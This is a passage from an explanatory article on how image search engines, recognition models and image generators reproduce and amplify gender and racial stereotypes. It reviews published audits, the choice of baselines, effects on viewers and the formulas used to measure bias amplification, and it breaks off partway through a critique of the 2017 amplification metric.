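# How image models reproduce and amplify racial and gender stereotypes

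## What it means for an image system to stereotype

Computer systems that find, label, describe or generate pictures of people tend to associate certain groups with certain jobs, traits and surroundings. An image search for a profession may return mostly men. Captioning software may call a person in a kitchen a woman with little evidence. An image generator given only a job title must still depict a person with a particular apparent gender and skin tone. Researchers have mostly studied these tendencies by counting how many women or people with darker skin appear in the pictures of each role and comparing that count with a baseline, and much of the disagreement in the field is about which baseline to use.

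The study of bias in computers predates image generators. Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed three sources of bias in 1996. Algorithmic bias became an academic subject around that time, according to OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science. Pre-existing bias comes from society and its institutions. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology. Emergent bias arises when people use a system that does not fit their abilities or values. Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) applied similar criticism to search engines. It grew out of a 2011 Google search for "black girls" that returned pornography on the first page. Noble argued from such cases that search results reflect the prejudices of society and of the people who build the engines. Google had changed the results for that query by the time the book appeared. Counting how often Black girls appeared in the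 results would have missed the problem, which was mainly how they were depicted. Researchers call harm of this kind representational harm.

### Whether a stereotype has to be false

A stereotype is a generalised association between a social group and a trait, role or setting, whether or not the association is statistically accurate. Philosophers disagree about whether accurate generalisations should count. *Stereotypes And Stereotyping* (Blum, 2004) reserves the word for generalisations that are false or misleading and that people hold on to despite counterevidence. Blum wants to clearly distinguish stereotypes from comparative statistics on income, health or schooling, which help to reveal injustice. On this view, the supposed "kernel of truth" in a stereotype is usually not one. A trait may be more common in one group than in another while most members of both lack it, but the stereotype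 implies that a large majority of the group have it.

In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, Beeghly argues that a stereotype can be true. Stereotypes often don't specify "most" or "all", as in "women are empathetic", and that sentence could well be true in a society that cultivates empathy mainly in girls. Beeghly's main example is *Nguyen v. INS*, a 2001 case in which the United States Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a law that required unmarried American fathers of children born abroad to do more than mothers to pass on their citizenship. Justice Kennedy defended the law on the grounds that mothers really do have a better chance of forming a bond with the child, and reasoned that the claim was therefore not a stereotype. Justice O'Connor replied in a dissent that overbroad generalisations about the sexes are impermissible "even when they enjoy empirical support". For Beeghly,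 the case shows that if stereotypes have to be false, a true average can be used to excuse the unequal treatment of individuals who may not fit it.

The wider definition is easier to apply to pictures because an auditor can measure how strongly a system links women with nursing before asking how that link compares with the facts. A single picture also cannot convey "usually". If nine nurses in ten are women, a system that draws a woman every time leaves out the tenth. Blum would presumably call that output misleading too, so the two definitions differ mainly over a system that draws women exactly nine times in ten.

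In *Stereotypes*, the economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) model how people come to exaggerate real differences between groups. They assume that people judging a group give too much weight to the types of people who are more common in it than in a reference group. The exaggeration is greatest when the groups are similar, and beliefs about a group shift when the reference group changes. Image systems can produce a similar distortion, though by other means.

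### How image systems learn about people

An image search engine indexes existing pictures, largely by the text that accompanies them, and ranks them against a query rather than generating new ones. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, point out that results can be biased without a biased algorithm or a prejudiced designer. If the available pictures are biased, a representative index of them will be too, which is an example of what Friedman and Nissenbaum call pre-existing bias.

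A recognition model labels the objects in a picture, the activity, and sometimes the kind of person doing it. Developers train it on photographs that people have labelled, and it learns both what each label looks like and which labels go together. These associations often help the model recognise things that are hard to see. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a spatula, which a model can predict when someone is cooking even if the spatula itself is unclear. A model can also use this kind of association to predict the cook's gender from the stove.

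A captioning model writes a sentence describing an image. It is trained on photographs paired with captions written by people; COCO, a widely used dataset, has five captions for each image. English descriptions of people often use "man" or "woman", so a model that imitates them will tend to choose one of the two words even when the person's gender is unclear from the image.

A text-to-image model, or image generator, works in the other direction. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, describe three components that current designs share. A text encoder turns the written prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an item so that related items lie close together. A generative network then transforms random noise into a compressed image that fits the embedding, and a decoder expands this into a full picture.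 Associations can enter at the first step. If the encoder places "doctor" close to men, the later steps start from that association. These models are usually trained on captioned images from the web. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a public collection of such images, using underspecified prompts. These prompts name a person's role but leave out gender, race and age, so the model has to fill them in.

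Vision-language models relate images and text for a range of tasks. CLIP, an early model still in common use, learned from captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Researchers use it to sort pictures into categories that were not labels in its training data, and some image generators use its text encoder to process prompts. Large vision-language models answer questions about images and write about them at length. Developers typically build them by joining an image encoder to a language model and training the combination on captioned pictures and example questions and answers. Such a model can recognize and caption images, and it may pick up associations from the language model's training text as well as from the pictures.

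### Compared with what

Calling a set of outputs skewed means comparing it with a baseline. The baseline may be equal shares for each group, which Smith and colleagues call demographic parity. It may be the real population, usually the workforce in the relevant job, and they call a match with this baseline proportional representation. Or it may be the model's training data.

Two common terms describe how a system's outputs compare with its training data. Reproduction means the outputs show a group association about as strongly as the training data do, and bias amplification means they show it more strongly. Two more terms describe how the outputs compare with the real population. Stereotype exaggeration means the outputs are more skewed than the population in the direction of the stereotype. In Kay and colleagues' example, 75% of workers in a job are men, but more than 75% of the people in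 the pictures are men. Under-representation means a group appears less often than in the population across all roles, whatever their stereotypes.

Suppose, for illustration, that women make up 40% of surveyors, 30% of the surveyors in a model's training images and 20% of the surveyors in its outputs. The model amplifies the stereotype because its outputs skew more male than its training images. It also exaggerates the stereotype because its outputs skew more male than the actual workforce. Half of the 20-point drop between the workforce and the outputs occurred before training, when people chose which photographs to take, publish and caption. The model introduced the other half.

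If the training images also showed 20% women and nothing else changed, there would be no amplification. The exaggeration would be just as large, because the outputs and the workforce would be the same, so a model that matches its training data can still give a false picture of surveyors. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the outputs alone, but they need different repairs. Removing all the amplification would close half of the gap between the outputs and the workforce in the first case and none of it in the second.

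Suppose 80% of librarians are women, but only 60% of the librarians in a model's images are. The images under-represent women by twenty percentage points, yet they weaken the stereotype of the librarian as a woman. One job is not enough to show that the model under-represents women in general; the shortfall would have to recur across jobs, whatever their gender balance. We also can't tell whether the model amplified its training data, because the example leaves that data out, as many published audits of commercial systems must.

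Seshadri and colleagues put the comparison into a formula that they adapt from Zhao and colleagues. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images for a job and T the percentage in the training images, then

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

For the surveyors in the original example, the formula gives 30 − 20, or ten points of amplification. With training images at 20%, it gives zero. Replacing T with the workforce share makes the formula measure exaggeration, which is twenty points for the surveyors in both versions and minus twenty for the librarians. The absolute values are a weakness because a job with 40% women in training and 60% in the outputs would score zero even though its lean has reversed. Seshadri and colleagues leave such jobs out of their analysis. The formula also uses equal shares, the 50, as the baseline for which way a job leans, even though its purpose is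 to compare a model with its data.

Exaggeration and under-representation can mask each other. Suppose a search engine exaggerates every job's existing gender imbalance by five percentage points and also lowers the share of women in every job by five points. A job with 30% women would then appear to have 20%, while a job with 70% women would still show 70% and look accurate despite both distortions. Kay and colleagues describe a similar pattern in real search results, which is a reason to distrust any audit that looks at only a few jobs or reports only an average.

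The choice of baseline is partly a choice of values. Someone who wants equal shares will see 60% for librarians as an improvement on the real share, and will object to 40% for surveyors even when that matches the population. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) presents BiasGraph, a tool that can measure a generator's distance from either a uniform distribution or one taken from real photographs or known statistics. Photographs are the riskier proxy for the world, as the surveyors' training images show. Matching a baseline also does not show that the outputs are harmless. Seshadri and colleagues remark that a model that merely preserves the bias of its data may still be undesirable, and the librarian example shows that a mismatch can weaken a stereotype. Researchers need separate evidence to establish whether outputs differ from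 the population, whether they differ from the training data, and whether the difference hurts anyone.

### Unequal accuracy is a different fault

A system can fail some groups far more often than others without linking any of them to a role or trait. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the April and May 2017 versions of software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that labels a face as female or male. They used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, grouped by gender and by skin type on a six-step scale from dermatology. Overall accuracy was 87.9% to 93.7%, but error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.0% to 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The European portraits tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru also examined the South African ones alone, where the resolution was comparable and skin type varied most.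 Error rates were again highest for darker-skinned women.

The study measured accuracy on portraits that each had a right answer, and nothing in the test connected a group with a job or a setting. When a generator receives the prompt "a surveyor", there is no right answer, so accuracy cannot measure its stereotypes. Even where right answers exist, a model can be equally accurate for women and men and still stereotype them. A captioning model could, for example, get gender wrong in 10% of pictures of women and 10% of pictures of men, with every error calling a female mechanic a man or a male nurse a woman.

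The two faults can still be closely related. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes, or ways of displaying gender, that were rare in the products' training data. A classifier that labels only a narrow range of faces as female comes close to applying a stereotype of how women look.

### Gender and race as labellers see them

Nearly all the studies count people by perceived gender or race, the category that a human or automated labeller assigns from appearance. This may differ from how the person identifies. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) observe in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that the people in image collections have rarely supplied their own labels, so most annotations are proxies. They add that research has treated gender as binary and has often treated race as a set of discrete categories.

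Researchers label the gender of people in images in different ways. Kay and colleagues had three paid online workers label each search result and took the majority answer. Zhao and colleagues inferred gender in COCO pictures from whether the captions mentioned a man or a woman, and discarded pictures whose captions mentioned both. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP and kept only the images for which it gave a gender a probability of at least 0.9. Kay and colleagues used two gender categories because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, their source for workforce data, reported only two. People who are neither men nor women do not appear in any of the three studies' figures. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge the omission and argue that guessing non-binary gender from a face would risk misrepresenting a marginalised group.

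Race is even harder to read from a picture. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead because skin varies widely within any racial category, and the categories differ between countries and change over time. Skin type is also a coarse measure, because the six-step scale they used is skewed towards lighter skin. They also merged its steps into "lighter" and "darker" to allow for errors in judging skin from photographs.

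Percentages from workforce statistics and from images measure different things. Workforce statistics come largely from surveys in which people report race and gender for themselves or their household, while image percentages record how strangers or software classify faces. For photographs of real people, this difference in method may explain some of the gap between the two. A generated figure has no identity behind its appearance, so the perceived category is the only one it has.

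## Image search compared with the real workforce

The simplest way to test whether pictures match reality is to compare image search results for a job with government statistics on how many women do it. Kay and colleagues made this comparison with Google in July 2013. Researchers have since repeated it with more categories, with race and age as well as gender, and outside the United States.

### Forty-five occupations

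Kay and colleagues started with 96 occupations that had an entry in the US labour statistics and an obvious search term, and downloaded the first 100 Google images for each. More than half of the searches were unusable. "Baker" returned people with that surname, "dishwasher" returned machines, and most pictures of firefighters were dark silhouettes, so the labellers could not agree on their gender. The remaining 45 occupations had about the same mix of mostly male and mostly female jobs as the full list of 535.

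The University of Washington reported when it announced the study that, for nearly half of the 45 occupations, the share of women in the pictures was within five percentage points of their share in the job. Some of the gaps were large, with women making up 27% of chief executives but 11% of those pictured, and 56% of authors but 25% of those pictured. Women were overrepresented in pictures of telemarketers, at 64% of the people shown but half of the actual workforce.

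Kay and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the share of women in a job's image search results from their share of its workforce. For a job where 50% of workers are women, it predicts that about 45% of the people pictured will be women, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.9% to 48.2%. The interval excludes 50%, which is reasonable evidence that women are under-represented, though modestly.

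The evidence for stereotype exaggeration is weaker. Kay and colleagues compared two curves that predict the log-odds of women in the pictures (the logarithm of the ratio of women to men). One uses the percentage of women in the job, which gives an S-shape that can exaggerate the imbalance in lopsided jobs. The other uses the log-odds of women in the job. The S-shaped curve fitted better, but the difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (z = 1.55, one-sided p = 0.06). A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.12. The comparison is also indirect, because the second curve can exaggerate the imbalance too if it is steep enough.

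A later audit of Google, Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018), gives more reason for doubt. The newspaper Valley News reported that men were over-represented in 57% of the jobs, and random error alone would produce about half. The trade publication HR Dive noted that 38% of the jobs had a workforce at least 80% male or 80% female, while only 21% of the searches were that lopsided. If image search exaggerated gender imbalances, the searches should have been more lopsided than the jobs. Pew used software to label gender, and its mistakes may explain part of the result, since errors in a nearly all-male set of pictures mislabel more men as women than women as men.

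Readers of this research often fail to distinguish between two baselines, the real workforce and equal shares of men and women. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, cites Kay and colleagues among others for the finding that image searches for jobs such as "engineer" skew heavily male. The engineer results did, but women's share of the images was within five percentage points of their share of the engineering workforce, with both around 13%, so the results fell short only by the standard of equal shares.

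Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, repeated the comparison with the 2020 workforce and added race. They found that image results for a job with 50% women would show 42% women, and results for a job with 22% people of colour, the proportion they give for the US workforce, would show 16%. The racial gap is smaller in percentage points but larger in proportion, with more than a quarter of the expected people of colour missing from the pictures, compared with about a sixth of the expected women.

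### Images, the workforce and the news

In the largest comparison, *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) searched Google for all 3,495 social categories in WordNet, a database of English words. The categories include jobs as well as roles such as "neighbour" and "friend". They collected the first 100 images for each category in August 2020, using new accounts and servers in New York, and got similar results from five cities in other countries. Software cropped the faces, and three workers labelled each one, from a pool of 6,392 recruited online.

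Each category has a score between −1 (every face was female) and 1 (every face was male). The percentage of men is 50 × (1 + score), so a score of 0.14 means 57% men and 43% women. The table converts the averages to percentages where that makes sense.

| Source | Categories | Average score | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Images, all categories | 2,986 | 0.14 | 43% |
| Google Images, occupations | 685 | 0.15 | 42.5% |
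| US labour statistics for 2019, same occupations | 685 | 0.08 | 46% |
| Google News text, all categories | 2,986 | 0.03 | none |
| Google News text, same occupations | 685 | 0.00 | none |

Guilbeault and colleagues call the under-representation of women "substantially worse" in images than in the labour statistics. The gap is 3.5 percentage points, close to the five points Kay and colleagues estimated for an evenly split job. With 685 occupations, it is much less likely to be an accident of which jobs the researchers picked. An average can't show whether male-dominated jobs looked more male than they are and female-dominated jobs more female.

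The text scores come from word embeddings, so they have no equivalent share. Guilbeault and colleagues used a model trained on more than 100 billion words of Google News from 2013, in which the distance between two words depends on how often they occur together. For each category, they measured the distance to a group of female words (such as "woman", "her" and "she") and to a matching group of male words, and took the difference. The image and text scores correlated at 0.5. The image scores were more extreme than the text scores for both male-leaning and female-leaning categories, and their average lean towards men was more than four times as strong.

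That ratio means little, because the two scales have different units. A face score is based on a count of people, whereas a text score is a difference between distances. The raw text scores ran only from −0.42, for "chairwoman", to 0.33, for "guy". Guilbeault and colleagues scaled the negative and positive scores separately so that these two words scored −1 and 1. A category halfway between neutral and "chairwoman" therefore scores −0.5. On the face scale, that score would mean 75% women, but in the news text it doesn't correspond to any percentage of women.

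Stretching also shifts the average. It multiplies female scores by about 2.4 and male scores by about 3, so raw scores of −0.1 and 0.1 become −0.24 and 0.30. Their average moves from zero to 0.03, the same size as the male lean reported for the text. Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern with other ways of rescaling, other gender words and several other language models. Those checks make it unlikely that one arbitrary choice produced the result, but they don't give the two scales a common unit. The correlation of 0.5 is safer than the ratio of four because it doesn't need a common unit.

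A fairer comparison comes from an experiment in the same paper, in which people looked up occupations and uploaded either a picture or a passage of news text. Annotators labelled every upload female, male or neutral, and the pictures were more strongly gendered by 0.42 on the scale from 0 to 1. Much of this difference must arise because a reporter can mention a doctor without mentioning gender, while a photograph of a doctor's face can hardly avoid suggesting it. The result supports the claim that images carry more gender information than text, but it doesn't show that people who publish pictures are more prejudiced than people who write news.

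Guilbeault and colleagues also asked 2,500 people which gender they most expected in each category, using a slider from −1 to 1. Images leaned 0.025 more male than these answers and text leaned 0.084 less male, so the images were closer to public opinion. People rated which gender they expected rather than estimating the share of women, so these gaps can't be converted into percentages of women either.

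### How the pictures show women

Counts don't show how people are depicted, as Noble's example showed. In their second study, Kay and colleagues had online workers rate the first eight men and first eight women for each job on adjectives such as "competent" and "provocative". The raters found people of the job's majority gender more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate. Kay and colleagues call the worst cases the "sexy construction worker problem", after the models in skimpy costumes and hard hats who appeared as female builders.

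The ratings alone can't show whether the pictures were worse or the raters were prejudiced against people in atypical jobs, but the costumed models suggest that the pictures were part of the problem. The first study also counted each of these models as a woman in construction, so a tally of faces can overstate how often a search shows women doing the work.

Women in online images also tend to be younger than the men, a difference that counting women doesn't measure. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, reused the Google pictures from August 2020 and added other collections. Labellers had sorted the faces into seven age groups, and they placed women on average 0.37 of a group younger than men. The groups cover different numbers of years, so the figure can't be converted exactly into years. For celebrities whose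 real ages were on record, the gap was 6.5 years on the film site IMDb, 5.35 years in Google Images and 3.27 years on Wikipedia.

US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. The census figures do not give age by gender for each occupation, so the researchers compared whole industries. In production and service work, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but in Google's images the men were older. The gap tended to be wider in jobs with higher status and pay, although those correlations were only about 0.1. The same association appeared when the researchers had ChatGPT write résumés, in which applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger than those with male names.

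### Later results and other countries

Metaxa and colleagues compared their figures with those of Kay and colleagues and found little improvement. Their 42% falls inside the earlier study's confidence interval, so it isn't evidence of a decline either. Results for one well-known search did change. Researchers at the University of Washington later found that "CEO" returned about as many women as the statistics would suggest, but "CEO United States" returned fewer. An audit that repeats only well-known searches could therefore find an improvement that doesn't extend to similar ones.

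For *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched for "person" outside the United States, using each country's main language and a service that made each search appear local. Because the word names no job, their baseline was equal shares of men and women. Results were about 90% male in Hungary and Turkey, about half male in Iceland and Finland, and only about 30% male in Belgium. Searches in countries with more gender inequality on a World Economic Forum index tended to return more men. The correlation was 0.47 across 37 countries in August 2021 and 0.50 across 52 countries that November, so inequality statistically accounts for about a quarter of the variation. For the 30 countries in both rounds, the two sets of results correlated at only 0.60, so a single search on a single day is a rough measure of any one country.

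The more recent audits mostly concern politicians. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) examined searches before the 2023 Swiss federal elections. Women made up 42.5% of the candidates on the electoral lists and about 39% of the people in the image results. Even searches for female candidates returned as many men as women.

Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, ran image searches for 84 parliamentary chambers in 56 countries in August 2023. Pictures for lower or single chambers showed 29.2% women, slightly above the worldwide average of 26.7% in parliaments. The pictures showed too few women for 20 chambers, including the US Senate, and too many for 21, with no clear difference for the rest. When Rohrbach and colleagues repeated the audit in 11 countries in March 2024, each additional percentage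 point of women in a chamber was associated with only half a point more in the pictures. The share of women varied less in the pictures than in the parliaments, whereas exaggeration would make it vary more. As in the Pew study, errors by the software that labelled the faces may have reduced the differences between the pictures for different chambers.

Searches for jobs and parliaments may also differ from what most people type. Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions in Pixels*, criticised earlier audits for relying on narrow, hand-picked sets of queries, and studied real users' searches instead. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, their results for general queries about people clustered around younger faces and light skin, and the most common skin tone was the second lightest on a ten-step scale.

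| Audit | Pictures collected | Baseline | Women in baseline | Women in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | July 2013 | evenly split US job | 50% | 45% |
| Metaxa and colleagues | by April 2021 | evenly split US job | 50% | 42% |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | August 2020 | average of 685 US occupations | 46% | 42.5% |
| *Campaigning through the lens of Google* | 2023 | Swiss electoral lists | 42.5% | 39% |
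| Rohrbach and colleagues | August 2023 | parliaments worldwide | 26.7% | 29.2% (lower chambers) |

The shortfall of women in image search results for occupations was about as large around 2020 as in 2013. It is harder to tell whether this has changed since, because the 2025 study of age reuses pictures from 2020, and the audits from 2023 and 2024 count politicians, whose names and portraits are unusually well documented. Results for ordinary jobs may have become more accurate without these studies detecting it.

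### What viewers do with the results

In their third study, Kay and colleagues rearranged real search results into sets of eight, ranging from all men to all women, and asked participants to pick one image to illustrate the job in a business presentation. Participants tended to pick someone of the job's majority gender, even after the analysis controlled for how professional or attractive each picture looked. They also rated mostly male results as better for mostly male jobs and mostly female results as better for mostly female jobs, but showed no general preference for men or women.

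The fourth study tested whether results change beliefs. Participants estimated the percentage of women in various jobs, and their estimates were fairly accurate. Two weeks later they saw a manipulated set of results and estimated again. With every quantity expressed as a share of women, the fitted equation was

new estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × old estimate + 0.070 × share in the results.

The often-quoted 7% comes from this equation, which predicts that replacing an all-male page with an all-female one would raise the estimate by seven percentage points. Google's actual errors were much smaller than that 100-point change. The 16-point shortfall of female chief executives would lower an estimate by about one point, and a five-point shortfall would lower it by about a third of a point. Kay and colleagues suggest that the effects of repeated exposure could add up, as researchers have argued about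 television, but they measured the effect only immediately after a single viewing.

Other experiments found larger effects. Rohrbach and colleagues showed 607 people in the United States and Britain a page of image results for their country's lower house, with either equal numbers of women and men or one woman to nine men. People who saw the skewed page then estimated the share of women in the house to be about 11 percentage points lower than people who saw the balanced page. The share of women on the two pages differed by 40 points, so the results had a weight of about 0.28, four times what Kay and colleagues measured. Participants had to look at the page for at least 20 seconds, which may have strengthened the effect. The skewed page was also far more male than the results Google actually returned.

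A second experiment with 781 Americans found a similar drop for race, of about 11 points, when the page showed few non-white politicians. People who gave lower estimates also tended to think candidates from the group were less likely to win. Rohrbach and colleagues interpret this as the pictures lowering people's estimates, which in turn lowers their view of the candidates' chances. They assigned the pictures at random but not the estimates, so the evidence for the second effect is weaker.

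Vlasceanu and Amodio chose jobs that few Americans know, such as peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). After participants saw a page of image results with equal numbers of men and women, 58% of their answers named a woman as the more likely member of the profession. After a page that was 90% male, 31% of answers did. Participants who then had to choose between a male and a female applicant picked the woman more often after the balanced page. In follow-up experiments, pages with 70% women shifted beliefs and hiring choices towards women. Participants knew little about these jobs, which may be why one page influenced them so much. However, the hiring choice came straight after the pictures, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers were testing.

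In March 2022, Guilbeault and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment, with a plan published in advance, in which participants did their own searches. A representative sample of 423 Americans each looked up 22 occupations in Google Images or Google News, while a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All participants then rated how strongly they associated various occupations with women or men. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings in the image group were 0.06 stronger than in either of the other groups, which were almost identical. Some occupations shifted much more than the average, including "model", which scored −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after image searches.

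Participants also took an implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed a stronger association than the control group, but its difference from the text group was not significant (p = 0.09). Three days later, only the image group still differed from the control group. That follow-up is the best evidence in these studies that an effect can last, but it rests on a test whose reliability psychologists dispute. Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results suggestive.

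The 2025 paper used a similar design with 459 people to study age. Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman in a job estimated the average age in that job to be 1.75 years lower than the control group did, and those who uploaded a picture of a man estimated it to be 0.64 years higher. The paper also reports a direct gap of 5.46 years between the two groups, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so some of the difference may reflect what they already believed.

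Metaxa and colleagues varied the proportions of women and people of colour in image search results for jobs and asked participants whether they would feel they belonged in the field. Participants' answers depended on both proportions and on their own gender and race.

### Ranking or supply

Kay and colleagues did not test how much of the skew came from the pictures on the web and how much from Google's ranking, and later work offers only indirect evidence.

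Several findings suggest that the skew comes more from which pictures are available than from how Google ranks them. Guilbeault and colleagues repeated their 2024 analysis with images from Wikipedia articles, which Google's ranking does not select, and again found stronger gender associations in images than in text. Women in the Wikipedia pictures were also 0.71 of an age group younger than men, nearly twice the gap in Google Images. If ranking were the main cause, the Wikipedia images should be less skewed. The Google images came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock-photo sites, so many different people had chosen what to publish. The parliamentary audit also fits this explanation. Most members of parliament probably have an official portrait online, so the supply of pictures is fairly complete, and Google's results were close to the real proportions on average.

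Ranking still matters, especially for the first few pictures. Eleven women among 100 images of chief executives are too few to match the workforce, but a search engine could still fill a first row of eight pictures with them. Pew Research Center found that women appeared lower than men in the results for many jobs. The difference between the results for "CEO" and "CEO United States" also suggests that the engine's choices matter, since pictures of female executives were clearly available, though adding a country may change which pictures count as relevant.

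Viewers' preferences could make image search results more stereotyped over time. Barnett (2021) reports in *How Getty and Shutterstock are combating algorithmic bias* that most image search engines rely on past downloads, which can keep more diverse pictures from appearing even after a stock-photo company has added them to its collection. People in the experiment by Kay and colleagues preferred pictures that matched the stereotype, so an engine that promotes whatever people choose would gradually move those pictures up the page.

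On this evidence, the supply of pictures probably explains most of the average shortfall of women, and ranking probably explains much of the difference between searches. To separate the two effects properly, a researcher would need to compare the first hundred results for a query with a sample, labelled by gender, of all the pictures Google could have returned.

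## Recognition models that exaggerate their training data

Researchers who audit image search can rarely tell how much of a skew comes from the engine and how much from the supply of pictures. Recognition models are easier to study because a researcher can train one on a public dataset, then compare how often women and men appear with each activity in the training images and in the model's predictions. Zhao and colleagues did this in 2017 and found that the predictions were more skewed than the training data. Their paper introduced the term "bias amplification" to the field and gave the first formula for measuring it.

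### From 33% men to 16%

Zhao and colleagues tested models on two tasks. For photographs from the imSitu dataset, a model had to name the activity and who or what played each role in it, such as a woman as the agent and a spatula as the tool. The researchers kept only 212 verbs for things people do, which left about 60,000 photographs. For COCO photographs, a model had to name the objects, from a list of 66, and the person's gender. Both models scored combinations of labels rather than each label separately.

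For an output o (an activity or object) and a gender g, the bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′),

where c(o, g) is the number of images with both labels and the sum runs over the genders. Men were the agents in 33% of the training images of cooking, so b(cooking, man) is 0.33 and b(cooking, woman) is 0.67. In the model's predictions for new images, men filled only 16% of the agent roles. The paper's abstract describes the same change as a disparity that grows from 33% to 68%, which is the gap between the women's share and the men's.

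To summarise a whole dataset, Zhao and colleagues took the gender that made up more than half of the training images for each output and averaged the change in its share:

mean amplification = (1/|O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)], over all pairs with b*(o, g) > 1/|G|.

Here b* is the score in the training data, b̃ the score in the predictions, |O| the number of outputs and |G| the number of genders, which is two. Cooking contributes 0.84 − 0.67, or 0.17.

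The average amplification was 0.050 for imSitu, on images held back from training, and 0.036 for COCO, though the paper's results table gives 0.032 for the same COCO images. Amplification tended to be larger for outputs that were already skewed, averaging 0.072 for verbs and 0.081 for objects when one gender's training share was above 70%. Only 46% of the verbs showed any amplification, so much of the average must come from a minority of verbs with large changes. The share of men among people "serving" fell from 40% in the training images to 12% in the predictions, and their share among people "tuning" rose from 88% to 100%.

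Zhao and colleagues also proposed a remedy that changes how final answers are chosen, without retraining the model. For each verb or object, the share of men across all the predictions must fall within five percentage points of their share in the training data. They call this a corpus-level constraint because it applies to the whole set of images, not to each image separately. An algorithm labels every image, checks the totals, penalises pairings of gender with a verb or object that are too frequent, and labels the images again, for up to 100 rounds. The answers most likely to change are those where the model gave the top options nearly equal scores.

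On a separate set of test images, the constraints reduced mean amplification from 0.042 to 0.025 for imSitu and from 0.040 to 0.021 for COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy. Individual verbs improved less. Men's share of cooking images rose only from 16% to 20%, and 102 verbs still broke their constraint, down from 149. The method also needs a large batch of images and assumes that they have the same gender ratios as the training data, so it might suit a photo archive but not an app that labels one picture at a time.

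### Why the likelier label wins

Even a recognition model that has learned its training data well often exaggerates the proportions in it, because it has to give a single answer for each image. Suppose 67% of cooking images show women, and in some cooking images the cook is too small or too blurred for the model to identify as a man or a woman. If the model has only the overall proportion to go on, "woman" is the best guess for each of these images, so it labels them all "woman" and is right 67% of the time. Labeling a random third of them "man" would restore the proportions but lower accuracy to about 56% (0.67² + 0.33²). Developers usually select models for accuracy, so in this case they would choose the model that amplifies the imbalance.

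The overall effect depends on how many images are unclear. If half the cooking images were unclear and the model labelled the other half correctly, it would report 83.5% women, close to the 84% that Zhao and colleagues observed. They did not measure how many cooks were hard to see, so the match may be a coincidence, but the mechanism can produce a change of that size.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived the effect for a simple classifier whose input measurements follow a different bell curve for each class. The closer the two curves are, the less the measurements help distinguish the classes, and the more the classifier relies on which class is more common. If 67% of the people are women, their formula implies that the most accurate possible classifier labels 70% of people as women when the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart.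 That rises to 79% at one standard deviation and 93% at half a standard deviation. Correcting this kind of amplification always makes the classifier less accurate.

Leino and colleagues also found a kind of amplification that developers can remove without losing accuracy. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a model by small corrections, tends to give too much weight to weakly informative features when training data are scarce. If most of those features point towards one class, the model predicts that class too often, even when both classes are equally common in the data.

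Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, measured how much of the amplification on imSitu comes from choosing one label by comparing a model's top answers with the probabilities behind them. If the model gives a 60% probability that a cook is a woman, the image adds one woman to the count of top answers but only 0.6 to the count of probabilities. Mean amplification was 0.097 in the top answers and 0.032 in the probabilities, so about two-thirds of it came from choosing one label. Jia and colleagues tentatively attribute the remaining third to overfitting, because the predicted probabilities became more extreme as the model overfitted. Their 0.097 is about twice the average that Zhao and colleagues reported for the same dataset with the same definition, so the proportions are probably more informative than the absolute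 amounts.

### Objections to the 2017 formula

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, agree that amplification is worth measuring but criticize the formula. It counts only the gender with more than half of the images for an activity, and it ignores how common each gender is in the dataset as a whole. It also can't show whether a person's gender influenced the predicted activity or the activity influenced the predicted gender.

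Counting only the majority gender when measuring bias amplification gives similar errors very different scores. Suppose 40 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women in a dataset are doing some task. A model scores 0.2 if its only error is missing those ten women, but 0.033 if its only error is labeling the other ten men as doing the task.

A score that ignores the overall gender balance can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a dataset has 90 pictures of men, 30 of them painting, and 30 pictures of women, 20 of them painting. Men are 60% of the painters, so the formula treats painting as a male activity. But only a third of the men are painting, compared with two-thirds of the women, so painting is associated with women. If a model exaggerates this association as far as possible by predicting painting for every woman and no man, men's share of the predicted painters falls from 60% to zero. The formula then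 returns −0.6, which would mean a large reduction in bias.

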